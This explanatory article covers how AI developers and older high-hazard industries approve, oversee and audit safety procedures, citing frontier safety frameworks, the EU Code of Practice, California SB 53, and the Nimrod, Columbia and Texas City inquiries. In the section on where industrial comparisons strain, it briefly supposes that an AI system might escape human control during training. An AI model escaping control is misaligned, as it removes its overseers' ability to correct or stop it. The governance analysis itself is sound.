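# Management approval and oversight of safety procedures in AI development

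## What approval and oversight of a safety procedure involve

A safety procedure is a written instruction that sets out who must do what, and when, to control a stated risk. Companies that build advanced AI have procedures for testing a model before release, protecting it from theft and responding when something goes wrong. Approval is a recorded decision, by a person with authority, that a procedure or something done under it is acceptable. Oversight is continuing supervision by people who do not do the work themselves. They check whether staff follow the approved procedures and whether those procedures are effective.

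### Policies, procedures and the layers between

The main reason to write this down is consistency. According to *Govern*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), risk management without policies can become subjective across an organisation and make risks worse over time.

Organisations usually stack the documents, with broad promises at the top and detailed instructions further down. The names of the layers vary. The University of South Carolina's *Policy & Standards*, written for information security, has five: policy, control objective, standard, procedure and guideline. The split that matters most is between policy and procedure, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Is it a policy, procedure or guideline* puts it simply: a policy covers what the organisation expects, a procedure covers who does what and when. For an AI company the stack might look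 like this (the examples are invented):

| Layer | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | The leaders' short statement of what safety they commit to and who answers for it | We will not release a model that helps people make biological weapons. The chief executive answers for this. |
| Safety objective | A result the organisation sets itself | A novice gets no more help from our model than from a web search. |
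| Safety requirement | A checkable condition that must hold if the company is to meet the objective | The released version completes at most 20% of a fixed set of weapons-related tasks. |
| Safety procedure | Who does what, and when | Before release, the test lead runs the tasks and an independent reviewer signs the result. |
| Record | Evidence that somebody did it | The signed test report, with date and model version. |

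Getting from the second row to the third is much harder than it looks in the table, and a later section deals with it. Even official definitions can be loose. US aviation law, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety Management Systems* (2015), defines a safety objective as "a measurable goal or desirable outcome", so a desirable outcome can count as an objective even if it can't be measured.

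### Four decisions that look like one

Approving a procedure creates a standing rule for future cases. Approving an exception lets one project depart from that rule. Accepting a residual risk means reviewing what could still go wrong with safeguards in place and agreeing to bear that risk. Approving a release makes a particular model available to particular users.

A team can follow every procedure for a model and still end up with a risk that nobody should accept, because whoever wrote the procedures did not foresee that model. A company can also have a clean test result and no exceptions to its procedures, and still decide not to release the model.

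People mix them up largely because one person often makes several of them at once. For example, before a US government computer system goes live, it needs what NIST's glossary calls an *authorization to operate*, in which a senior official both permits the system to run and explicitly accepts the risk. This is fine as long as the official knows that they are doing both.

NASA separates the decision to grant relief from a requirement from the decision to accept the added risk. *Requesting Relief from Agency Mission Assurance Requirements* (2021) requires a project seeking relief to name the requirement, explain why it cannot or should not comply, state how the risk changes and for whom, and set out what it will do instead. The project must also include the findings of the safety authority attached to it. If human safety is at stake, the people who will bear the risk, or their official spokespersons,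 must formally agree to it. Approved relief takes effect only once the appropriate authorities have also accepted any increase in risk. NASA treats such requests as a normal part of setting good requirements. In its software rules, it calls the permission a "deviation" if granted before the requirement comes under formal change control and a "waiver" if granted afterwards.

The size of a risk should determine who may accept it. In American weapons programmes, a programme manager can accept a medium or low safety risk, but only the acquisition chief of the service or agency can accept a high one. The Code of Federal Regulations likewise requires aviation companies to identify which levels of management may accept safety risk. The person deciding also needs to compare the risk with the organisation's risk tolerance, which is the most risk it says it will accept, ideally stated as a probability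 and a severity of harm. In practice, many organisations multiply rough scores for likelihood and impact, or rate risks red, amber or green. NIST lists both methods as options, but a rating such as amber gives an executive little information about how many people might get hurt.

For AI, the most detailed official text on these decisions is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice for companies with the most advanced models. Companies that sign it commit to proceed with a model only if they have determined its risks are acceptable, with a safety margin in case, for example, tests understate what the model can do. The Code is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that companies may show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways, and that the Commission can enforce the Act's rules for such models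 from 2 August 2026.

### Who approves, who oversees, who audits

Approval happens on a particular date, while oversight is ongoing. A board that approved a procedure in March and has not asked about it since is not overseeing it. An audit is a check, usually after the fact, by people who neither wrote the procedure nor work under it.

Signatories of the European Code must also assess their own procedures at least every 12 months once a model is on the market. They assess both adequacy, meaning whether the procedures suit the risks, and adherence, meaning whether staff followed them. The adherence assessment covers every known lapse and the reason for it.

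Engineers build the model and carry out most of the procedures. They are usually the first to see a failure and can report it, but they should not accept a serious risk on the company's behalf. The safety team designs tests, interprets results and makes recommendations. It can also block a release only if someone more senior has delegated that authority to it.

The accountable executive is the named senior person who answers for safety and controls the money and staff it needs. The term comes from aviation, where the Code of Federal Regulations gives this person final authority over operations, control of budget and personnel, and ultimate responsibility for the safety of those operations. The accountable executive must also sign the safety policy. This person can approve or reject a procedure and fund what follows from either decision, but cannot serve as an independent check on their own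 decisions.

The European Code's model arrangement makes the heads of research or product responsible for managing the risks that their work creates. It gives the monitoring to a different executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product and so has less to gain from a launch. The Code also asks boards and executives to see that these people get staff, money, information and the computing power that a safety team needs to run its tests.

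The board can hire and dismiss the chief executive, set the risk tolerance and demand reports. It meets a few times a year and mostly sees what executives choose to show it. A board risk or audit committee has more time for detail, but only the powers the board gives it. The European Commission accepts either such a committee or a suitable independent body as the overseer.

Internal audit is a team inside the company, independent of those it checks, that tests whether controls work and reports to the board. It should be able to open any record but should not approve procedures or releases, because it would later have to audit its own decisions. External auditors are more independent of the company. The Code's definition of "independent external" rules out financial, operational or management dependence on it. However, external auditors see only what a contract or a law entitles them to see.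 They can publish an unfavourable opinion but cannot stop a release unless someone has given them that power.

The Code defines a safety framework as "confirmed" once it has received the required approvals "under the applicable governance procedures". Those are largely the company's own procedures, so the company has a large say in whose approval is required.

### What the procedures cover in AI development

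Most of the published material is in frontier safety frameworks, which are AI companies' public policies on how they identify, assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are examples. METR, a research organisation, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the first framework to September 2023 and counts twelve companies with one by December 2025. Although people call them policies, these documents usually combine several of the layers in the table above.

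California has since made these frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. The state's Senate Bill 53 (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies in full to companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must write, publish and comply with a framework, and review it every year. The law lists ten topics for the framework, including "internal governance practices", but does not specify who must approve what. This is consistent with a California State Assembly committee analysis, which describes the bill as "very light-touch" and focused on transparency.

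The activities that these procedures govern are fairly consistent from company to company.

Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Nine of the twelve frameworks set thresholds for such abilities. Seven commit the company to drawing out the model's full abilities during testing, because a low score may otherwise reflect only a lack of effort by the testers.

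Safeguards limit what users can get out of a released model. Developers can train the model to refuse requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or restrict access to vetted customers. All twelve frameworks include such safeguards.

Eleven cover the protection of model weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters. The European Commission requires companies to plan for several types of attacker, including a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

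Internal use needs its own procedures because a model can do damage inside the company before any customer uses it. Under the Californian law, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of this risk, every three months by default.

Incident response covers what staff do, and whom they tell, after something goes wrong. Signatories of the European Code have two days to report that their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days if it was involved in a death. California allows 15 days to report most critical incidents and 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger.

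Finally there are conditions for halting. Nine frameworks state when the company would stop a deployment and eight when it would stop development.

METR's counts record whether a topic appears in a framework, not how strict the wording is. Some of the frameworks have also changed since the comparison, which uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, while METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.1.

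### One rule, from draft to audit

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a full framework for an imaginary developer. A single rule is easier to follow, so suppose a company wants a rule that no model can be released until the safety team has reviewed a dangerous-capability test.

Drafters first debate what the procedure's terms mean. "Release" might or might not include a trial with one customer, so they borrow from Californian law, which counts a model as deployed once a third party can use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. "Reviewed" is a bigger problem, because a reviewer could read a terrible result, initial it and let the launch go ahead without breaking the rule. The drafters therefore add detail. The test lead runs the weapons-related tasks on the final version with its safeguards switched off, and a reviewer who did not work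 on the model signs the result. If the result is above 20%, the release waits until engineers have added safeguards and a second test, in which a team tries to break them, gives a result of 20% or below.

The chief executive, as the accountable executive, signs the procedure and assigns two reviewers and a computing budget to it. The board's risk committee asks for quarterly reports. At this point the company has approved the procedure, but nobody has accepted the risk from any model.

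The first two models pass. Each time the reviewer files a record, and each time the chief executive separately approves the release.

The third model scores 31%. The reviewer writes "fail" and the release stops, as the procedure requires. Engineers add a filter, but the second test will take three weeks and the launch is in eight days. The head of product asks for an exception to give fifty vetted business customers access on launch day, with the filter on, and to finish the test afterwards.

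The head of safety has authority over exceptions and approves this one on condition that staff check the customers' logs every day. The chief executive must also decide whether to accept the added risk, because only the chief executive can accept risk above the company's tolerance. The chief executive accepts it in writing for those fifty customers, informs the risk committee the same day, and then approves the limited release. A different chief executive might well have refused, and the procedure would have worked equally well. The second test result is 9%, and the company proceeds to general release.

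At the end of the year, internal audit reviews all seven of the company's releases. The auditors find that the reviewer's signature for one release is dated two days after the launch, and that nobody checked the fifty customers' logs on the first weekend. In both cases staff didn't follow the procedure, which the company can fix with reminders and a software lock. The auditors also find that the procedure itself is inadequate. Staff followed it correctly for one model, which passed its test but turned out to be very good at breaking into computer networks, an ability the procedure doesn't check for. The auditors report their findings to the risk committee, not to the chief executive whose decisions they were checking.

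People who think about AI safety disagree about which part of this process matters most. Some say it is the chief executive's signature, because without it there would be no reviewers, no budget and nobody to answer for the result. Others say it is a reviewer who knows enough to recognise a bad result and feels free to write "fail", whatever the documents say. A third group would not rely on any of this until someone from outside the company had checked it. Some people, including many in the companies, think nobody understands these risks well enough yet to fix the rules in advance, and that developers need room to use their judgement.

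## The case for management approval, from nuclear power, aviation and chemical plants

The first argument from people who put management approval first is that managers control money and time. A safety engineer who thinks a test needs three more weeks can ask for them, but only someone who controls the launch date can grant them. The same goes for hiring a second reviewer or buying computing power for tests. Once senior managers have approved a procedure that requires those three weeks, the engineer is doing what the company has already agreed to and no longer has to persuade someone, usually more senior, before every launch.

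Supporters also want it to be clear who is accountable for a decision. Dozens of people contribute to the release of a model, and after an accident each of them can truthfully say that someone else made the final decision. An executive's signature establishes in advance who will have to explain it. Supporters expect this to change behaviour before anything goes wrong, because an executive who may have to defend a document in public has a reason to read it before signing.

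A written procedure stays in place even if the engineer who knew why a test mattered leaves. Managers can also approve a rule when nobody is losing money by it, and the rule still applies shortly before a launch. Anyone who wants to depart from it then has to ask, and someone has to agree on the record.

US law has applied these ideas to dangerous industries for decades. Its requirements for managers differ a good deal between nuclear plants, airlines and chemical plants.

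### Nuclear plants: inspectors who don't answer to the schedule

In 1970, the US government issued *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants*, usually known as Appendix B. Its eighteen criteria apply to all work affecting a plant's safety-related functions, from design and purchasing to repairs and refuelling. A company can hire contractors to run its quality programme, but it remains responsible for it.

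The first criterion requires that people who check other people's work have enough authority to identify problems, propose solutions and verify that someone has carried them out. They must also report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations" (eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations). An inspector who reports to the manager in charge of finishing a reactor on time does not have that independence.

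Staff must follow written instructions, procedures or drawings for any activity that affects quality, and these must include criteria for judging whether the work succeeded. Authorised people review each document for adequacy and approve it before use, and the company must make sure that people use the approved version where the work happens. The organisation that approved the original also reviews and approves any later change, unless the company names another responsible organisation. A crew that finds a step awkward therefore can't change it on site without that approval.

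Someone other than the designer must check each design, although the checker can be a colleague from the same organisation. Likewise, nobody may inspect their own work. Companies may also have to set "hold points", where work stops until a designated representative agrees that it can continue. An AI company's rule against releasing anything before a safety review is effectively a hold point.

When the company finds a serious problem, it must identify the cause, act to prevent a repeat and report both to "appropriate levels of management". Trained people with no direct responsibility for an area must audit it periodically, and the managers responsible for it must review the results. The company re-audits weak areas where necessary.

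This strongly supports written procedures and independent checkers, but it is weaker support for requiring the chief executive to sign. Appendix B doesn't name an executive who must approve the procedures, and its audit criterion sends findings to the managers of the audited area without mentioning a board.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes safety standards for nuclear work worldwide, puts more weight on the top of the organisation. Its *Leadership and Management for Safety* (2016) sets requirements for leadership and for a management system, and says that both must be sustained and continuously improved. It also calls for a systemic approach that considers how technical, human and organisational factors interact. This implies that a manager who approves a good procedure but then sets a timetable that makes it impossible to follow has failed at the job.

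### Airlines: one person who answers for safety

Aviation law is much more specific about top management's role. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first required airlines to run safety management systems in 2015, and its rule provides for a single accountable executive who controls both budget and staff.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the safety policy that the accountable executive signs must include the company's safety objectives, a clear statement about providing the necessary resources and a policy on what employees must report. It must also define unacceptable behaviour and include a code of ethics that makes clear safety is the company's highest priority. Requiring the resources statement from the person who controls the budget makes sense, because an executive who has promised the resources in writing and has the power to provide them can't later blame the finance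 department for a shortage.

After signing, the accountable executive must also regularly review the company's safety performance and direct action where it is substandard. The executive appoints managers to look for hazards and monitor whether controls work. These managers must report back regularly, including on any need for improvement. Employees must have a confidential way to report hazards without fear of reprisal, so that the executive does not rely only on the managers whose work is in question.

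Before an airline implements a risk control for a new procedure or a new or revised system, it must analyse the hazards and decide whether the remaining risk will be acceptable with the control in place. It keeps the records for as long as the control is relevant to its operations, so an inspector can later compare what managers expected with what happened.

These requirements have spread well beyond the big airlines. Charter operators that were already flying in May 2024 have until May 2027 to comply, and so do many manufacturers. The eCFR's *Components of Airport Safety Management System* similarly requires airports to name an accountable executive who signs a safety policy. If a charter company has one pilot who does everything, the FAA doesn't require a confidential reporting system but still requires a signed safety policy. The signature seems to add little in that case, because the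 pilot is already clearly responsible.

### Chemical plants: authorisation for every real change

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety, issued the chemical rule, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), to prevent chemical accidents or minimise their consequences. The rule covers processes that involve more than a set quantity of a listed substance, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine or 100 pounds of phosgene, and many that involve large amounts of flammable gas or liquid.

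The current text of eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* requires a company to write operating procedures for each process it covers, including start-up, normal running and emergency shutdown, and to certify every year that these procedures are current and accurate. The annual certification addresses the common problem of people improving or shortcutting a procedure in practice without anyone updating the document. However, a manager can sign the certificate without checking the procedures.

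At least every three years, the company must certify that it has audited its compliance, checking that its procedures are adequate and that people follow them. It must document a response to every finding and keep the two latest audit reports. The rule requires only that one auditor know the process. Impartiality appears only in the non-binding guidance attached to the rule, so the chemical rule is looser than the nuclear one on this point.

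Its most distinctive part is called management of change. A company must have written procedures for any change to chemicals, technology, equipment or operating procedures, except for a "replacement in kind", meaning one that meets the original design specification. Before making a change, the company must use those procedures to address the technical basis for the change, its effects on safety, health and operating procedures, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The rule sets no minimum seniority for that person.

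### One change, from proposal to restart

Suppose a plant makes a solvent from chlorine, and a production engineer wants to use a new catalyst that would raise output by a tenth. (The plant and its numbers are invented, but the steps follow the rule and its guidance.)

The engineer first has to decide whether switching catalysts counts as a change. Replacing a worn valve with one that meets the same specification would not. The new catalyst behaves differently from the old one, so the switch needs authorisation. In a plant without such a rule, the purchasing department might have ordered the new catalyst without anyone's approval.

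The engineer fills in a change form, giving the technical basis for the change and its expected effects on safety. The supplier's brochure describes the new catalyst as equivalent to the old one. That might satisfy an engineer who wants the extra output, but it probably won't satisfy a safety manager who has to sign the form, so the engineer asks the supplier for heat measurements. The need for approval has improved the proposal before anyone has approved it.

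The eCFR guidance suggests that one authorised person with a checklist may be enough for a minor change that everyone understands. For a complex change, it suggests a hazard evaluation and approvals from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. The plant chooses the evaluation and puts an experienced operator on the team. The measurements show that the new catalyst releases heat faster. If the cooling pump failed, operators would have four minutes to stop the chlorine instead of fifteen. The operator on the team remembers that the pump has failed twice this year. The team recommends an automatic shut-off. This finding came from a calculation and the operator's knowledge of the pump, not from anyone's signature.

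The shut-off costs $150,000 and would mean nine days of lost production. The production engineer proposes to run the new catalyst for a month first, with an extra operator watching the temperature. This would be a temporary change, which needs the same review as a permanent one. According to the guidance, temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes, and they tend to become permanent if nobody sets and monitors a time limit. The safety manager refuses to sign. The plant manager, who controls both the budget and the production schedule, then agrees to pay for the shut-off and accept the nine days. Management approval adds most in a case like this, because the safety manager can block the unsafe option but has no power to fund the safe one.

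While engineers install the shut-off, the plant updates its diagrams, temperature limits and operating procedures, and trains the operators, maintenance staff and contract workers whose jobs will change. The rule requires this training before the restart, when managers are most tempted to postpone it.

Before any chlorine goes back into the process, a pre-startup review confirms that the equipment matches the design, that adequate procedures are in place and that the training is complete. The reviewer finds that one of the four shifts has missed its training, so the restart is delayed by two days. The plant manager then authorises the restart in writing. The federal rule requires the review but not the manager's signature, which is required by the plant's own change procedure.

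From then on, operators can adjust the temperature within the new limits. They need a new approval only to go outside those limits.

### Carrying the structure over to AI

An AI company could work like this, according to two papers that propose similar structures. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) adapts a model that became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, especially in banking. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) combines practices from several industries, including aviation and nuclear power, with newer ones from AI companies.

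| Task | Schuett | Campos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Make decisions and manage the risk | Research and product managers, up to the chief technology or scientific officer | A senior manager named as owner of each risk, and a senior risk committee |
| Advise and challenge | Risk, legal and compliance teams | A chief risk officer and a central risk team |
| Audit | Internal audit, with external audit as a complement | Internal audit, external auditors or both |
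| Oversee management | The board, mainly through its audit committee | The board, usually through an audit or risk committee |

The "lines of defence" in Schuett's title are the first three rows. Managers who create a risk are the first line and have to manage it themselves. The second line provides expertise they lack, for example by drafting procedures, and monitors and challenges what they do. Internal audit, the third line, checks the work of the other two and reports to the board.

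Schuett argues for that last reporting line on the grounds that a board can't sensibly use its power to replace the chief executive if the chief executive is also its only source of information about how things are going. The board needs what Schuett calls an independent ally inside the company. External auditors can help, but they may lack context, companies may not want to show them sensitive research, and an audit usually covers only one point in time.

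In 2022, Schuett found no public evidence that big technology companies or smaller AI labs had adopted the model. The big companies had internal audit teams, but these often neglected AI's risks to society. Labs the size of OpenAI and DeepMind at the time usually had no internal audit team.

Campos and colleagues propose giving every risk a named owner in senior management and an entry in a register where any employee can check its status. The entry would give the level of risk before and after safeguards, and a plan with deadlines, responsibilities and resources. Senior managers would follow go/no-go rules written in advance. If the company couldn't achieve the safeguards required for a given level of capability, it would pause development until it could. The chief risk officer would be responsible for the process but own none of the risks, a separation much like the one in the European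 Code.

An airline has one accountable executive who must answer for its total risk, and neither proposal includes an equivalent. Schuett warns that splitting ultimate responsibility between executives can dilute it, but still places it with whoever leads research or product development. Campos and colleagues assign responsibility for each risk separately. A model that is slightly too dangerous in four different ways might then have four owners, each of whom finds their own risk tolerable. To get the full benefit of aviation's approach, an AI company would need to make one person accountable for the total, presumably the chief executive.

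The three-lines model also has a mixed reputation in finance, where people have used it longest. The main complaints, according to Schuett, start with the first line, which has often had incentives to put profit before caution. The second line can be too close to the people it is supposed to challenge, or know too little to challenge them, and may not notice that it sees only what the first line chooses to show. When several groups are responsible for a risk, each can assume that another is handling it. Schuett sees these problems as reasons to implement the model well rather than abandon it. That is plausible, but Schuett found no good study of whether the model reduces risk.

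### Where the comparison strains

An AI developer would have trouble filling in the chemical engineer's change form. A chemical plant must compile written information on toxicity, reactivity and safe operating limits before it starts its hazard analysis, and much of this is established chemistry. AI developers have no comparable reference data on when a language model becomes dangerous. Campos and colleagues accept that it is still hard to quantify how a model's capabilities lead to harm. They also note that, as of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated a method that could give strong assurance that a large language model with dangerous capabilities is safe.

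Developers can be wrong about where the danger comes from. A model that didn't learn the relevant facts in training could still help with biological weapons, because models can now read very long documents and a user can supply the missing facts in the request. Campos and colleagues use this example to show why testers must look for hazards that nobody listed in advance. It also shows how an executive could approve a careful analysis of the wrong source of danger.

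The other difficulty is that a model changes continually during training, whereas a chemical plant changes on particular days and otherwise stays roughly as its managers approved it. After training, developers can also make a model more capable with better prompts or new tools, without altering the model itself. An aircraft's safety risks begin when it flies, as Campos and colleagues point out, but an AI system might escape human control during training, in which case approval at release would come too late.

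The proposal addresses the speed problem by moving most of the work before the final training run. While still planning the model, a company can decide how much risk it will accept, work out how harm might happen and set the thresholds for action. It can use scaling laws, which relate the resources used in training to a model's performance, to predict which thresholds the model will cross and prepare the safeguards in time. During training, the company then has to take measurements and look for unexpected hazards. Starting early also helps because good security takes a long time to build, and managers find it easier to approve an expensive safeguard when the release date is still far off. If something unexpected happens, the proposal includes a way to bring a decision quickly to senior management.

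The chemical rule suggests a further reply to the objection about speed. Its guidance lists "computer program revisions" among the changes to equipment that need managing, so the rule already covers some software. Under the rule, managers don't have to approve each turn of a valve. They approve limits, and operators are free to act within them. An AI company could likewise approve a training run up to a given amount of computing power and a given score on dangerous-capability tests, then require a new decision if the run exceeds either. Engineers could make hundreds of changes a day within those limits without filling in a form, so the objection about speed applies mostly to approving each change separately.

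The objection from ignorance is harder to answer, because limits are only useful if someone knows roughly where to set them. Scaling laws help with planning but can fail to predict a particular dangerous ability, so Campos and colleagues want repeated tests throughout training, regardless of the predictions. Supporters of approval can add that uncertainty makes a named decision-maker more important, because someone will take the risk either way, and it should not be whichever engineer happens to start the run. This is a good argument for having an executive decide, though it gives no reason to expect the decision to be correct.

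The older industries also give their managers a standard to apply. For aircraft, the FAA sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight. Campos and colleagues wrote that no AI developer had yet explicitly set a comparable figure for itself or received one from a regulator. They think regulators should in principle set the figure, and until they do, companies should choose one, consult publicly on it and write it down. An AI executive who approves a model today is often choosing the standard as well as judging whether the model meets it.

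Schuett acknowledges that the case rests largely on plausibility because the evidence is so thin. One objection is that finding gaps in a company's defences may depend much more on its people than on how it organises them. Schuett answers that a company needs both a good structure and able, willing people. The chemical plant needed the operator who remembered the pump as well as the manager who paid for the shut-off.

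## The case that culture and expertise matter more than signed documents

The same people could have signed the chemical plant's change form even if nobody had asked the operator who remembered the pump failures. People who put culture and expertise first think forms are often signed this way. To them, a signature shows that somebody agreed to a document, which is weak evidence that anybody understood the danger. They go further and argue that paperwork can hide danger, because people who see an approved safety document reasonably assume that someone else has done the checking.

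Their best evidence comes from official inquiries into accidents at organisations that had plenty of procedures and approvals.

### Nimrod: a safety case that its approvers didn't read

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft designed in the 1960s, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot-air pipe in a compartment the crew could not get to.

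From 2002, regulations required military aircraft to have a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and the Ministry of Defence team in charge of the aircraft did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. This looks sensible, with an expert author, a customer who had to approve the work and a separate company to check it.

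BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard from the hot-air pipe. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE deliberately hid the scale of this from its customer. The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project and signed off BAE's reports without reading them carefully. QinetiQ signed them off without reading any of them. Haddon-Cave said in a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The ministry's team then worked through the outstanding hazards itself and rated the fatal one "tolerable".

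Some of the errors were so basic that a mechanic could have corrected them. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the British military regulator's guidance for people who write these documents today, lists several:

| Claim in the safety case | Actual state of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| The compartment had fire detection and suppression | It had neither |
| The hot-air pipe was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
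| Insulation kept the surface of the pipe cooler | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some sections |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006, operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight |

Nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. The full version was available on one computer terminal, at a BAE site. Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the people involved treated the safety case as a form to complete.

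The imaginary fire protection is the clearest example of paperwork hiding a danger. As the Military Aviation Authority notes, an engineer who believed that the compartment could put out its own fires had less reason to think hard about how one might start. However, the design flaws dated from 1969, and nobody had dealt with them in the decades before safety cases became compulsory. Haddon-Cave called the safety case the best opportunity anyone had to find them, and although a bad document wasted that opportunity, doing without the document would not have created a better one.

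### Columbia and the normalization of deviance

The people who approved the Nimrod safety case had false information, whereas NASA's managers approved space shuttle flights despite having largely accurate information about the shuttle.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after its launch in 1986 when a rubber seal failed in cold weather. A few engineers had warned against launching at that temperature. In a 1996 book about the accident, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the underlying problem "normalization of deviance", meaning that people come to accept a departure from the design as normal because nothing terrible has happened yet. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule. A team finds some damage, reviews it properly and approves the next flight. When the flight returns safely, the team treats that amount of damage as acceptable and judges slightly worse damage against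 it. Formal approval can speed this up, because each signature becomes a precedent for the next.

Columbia followed the same pattern 17 years later. Insulating foam regularly broke off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch, although the original design requirements did not allow it. In October 2002, a piece hit a booster. Managers had always logged foam loss from that part of the tank as an "in-flight anomaly", but this time they recorded it as a follow-up action due after the next launch. At the formal readiness review for that launch, they accepted with little question a set of charts that concluded the foam was not a safety issue.

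On 16 January 2003, foam hit Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after lift-off. The chair of the mission's management team had attended the earlier review without objecting, but later looked up its charts and called their reasoning "lousy" in an email. Most of the chair's questions about the foam were about its effect on the next mission. Engineers assessing the damage wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers turned them down. The shuttle broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

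According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. The board found that NASA had let independent checks erode in favour of "detailed processes that produce massive amounts of data and unwarranted consensus". The engineers assessing the damage had the right expertise, but their instructions were vague and they had little direct contact with the managers making the decisions.

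"Culture" is a broad term here, because the board's list of organisational causes also includes years of tight budgets and pressure to keep to the schedule. NASA's headquarters was set on launching a major part of the space station by 19 February 2004, and by December 2002 its managers had used up every spare day in the plan. Senior people chose that date and those budgets, so the culture the board criticised resulted partly from management decisions.

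### Texas City: the wrong kind of safety

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. Workers were restarting a unit and had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The chemical rule already applied to refineries, so BP had to write start-up procedures and certify them every year.

BP's managers also had figures that seemed to show their approach was working. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former secretary of state James Baker, studied the company's safety culture after the accident. CBS News reported that the panel found BP had significantly reduced personal injuries and had mistakenly taken this as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of fires and explosions. The two have different causes, since gloves and handrails prevent many cuts and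 falls but don't stop a tower from overflowing. Explosions are also so rare that people can, in the panel's words, "forget to be afraid", and a refinery can go years without one while its defences get worse.

The problem extended beyond one badly run site. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that had urged BP to set up the panel, the panel found "material deficiencies" in the safety of BP's five US refineries.

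Texas City supports the argument about paperwork less well than Nimrod does. The panel criticized BP for giving too little attention to one kind of risk, and better documents about that risk might have helped. But the accident shows how a company can collect reassuring safety figures for years without learning much about its most serious hazard.

### Work that demonstrates safety and work that creates it

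All three organisations employed people to work on safety and could have produced many documents to prove it. Drew Rae and David Provan, who study how organisations manage safety, distinguish between "safety work" (anything people do in the name of safety) and "the safety of work" (how likely the job itself is to hurt someone). Much safety work serves to show a regulator, a customer or a boss that the job is safe. Only some of it makes the job safer, by changing how people do it or what equipment they use. The Nimrod's hazard reports served to show that the aircraft was safe, whereas fitting a fire suppression system in the compartment would have made it safer.

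Rae, Provan and colleagues use the term "safety clutter" for procedures, forms and roles that pile up without making the work safer. Clutter tends to grow because it is easier to add a form after an accident than to remove one, and few managers want to have abolished a safety check shortly before something went wrong. Clutter wastes time, and staff learn from it that safety paperwork is pointless, so they skim the few pages that matter. Haddon-Cave complained in the speech that military safety cases gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and that consultants padded them to justify their invoices.

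The distinction is much easier to draw after an accident than before one, and plenty of work falls on both sides of it. The chemical plant's change form was paperwork, but it led to the heat measurements. A fair test of any document is whether filling it in could change what someone does next. The Nimrod safety case could have done so if anyone involved had been willing to find a problem.

### What highly reliable organisations do

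From the 1980s, researchers including Karlene Roberts studied organisations that do dangerous, complicated work and rarely have serious accidents. The early cases were a nuclear power plant, air traffic control and nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, where many of the crew are about 20 years old. The researchers called these "high-reliability organisations". In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe set out five principles that they share:

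- Preoccupation with failure. Staff treat a near miss as a sign that something is wrong, while other organisations might take it as proof that their defences worked.
- Reluctance to simplify. Staff distrust convenient labels. At NASA, people classed the foam damage as a maintenance matter, which made it easy to dismiss.
- Sensitivity to operations. Managers keep track of what is happening on the deck or in the control room, even when it differs from the plan.
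- Commitment to resilience. The organisation spends money on training and spare capacity so that it can recover from events that nobody planned for.
- Deference to expertise. The person who knows most about a problem makes the decision, whatever their rank.

Deference to expertise can conflict with management approval, which gives the decision to the most senior person. An executive who signs off a dangerous-capability test probably knows less about it than the person who ran it. One way to reduce the conflict is to let an expert at any level halt a release, while still requiring an executive's signature to proceed. Some of those halts would be false alarms.

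Expertise can also be a problem. Some air accidents happened because the rest of the crew were too timid to correct the captain, who is often the most senior and experienced person in the cockpit. Crews now train to speak up rather than defer.

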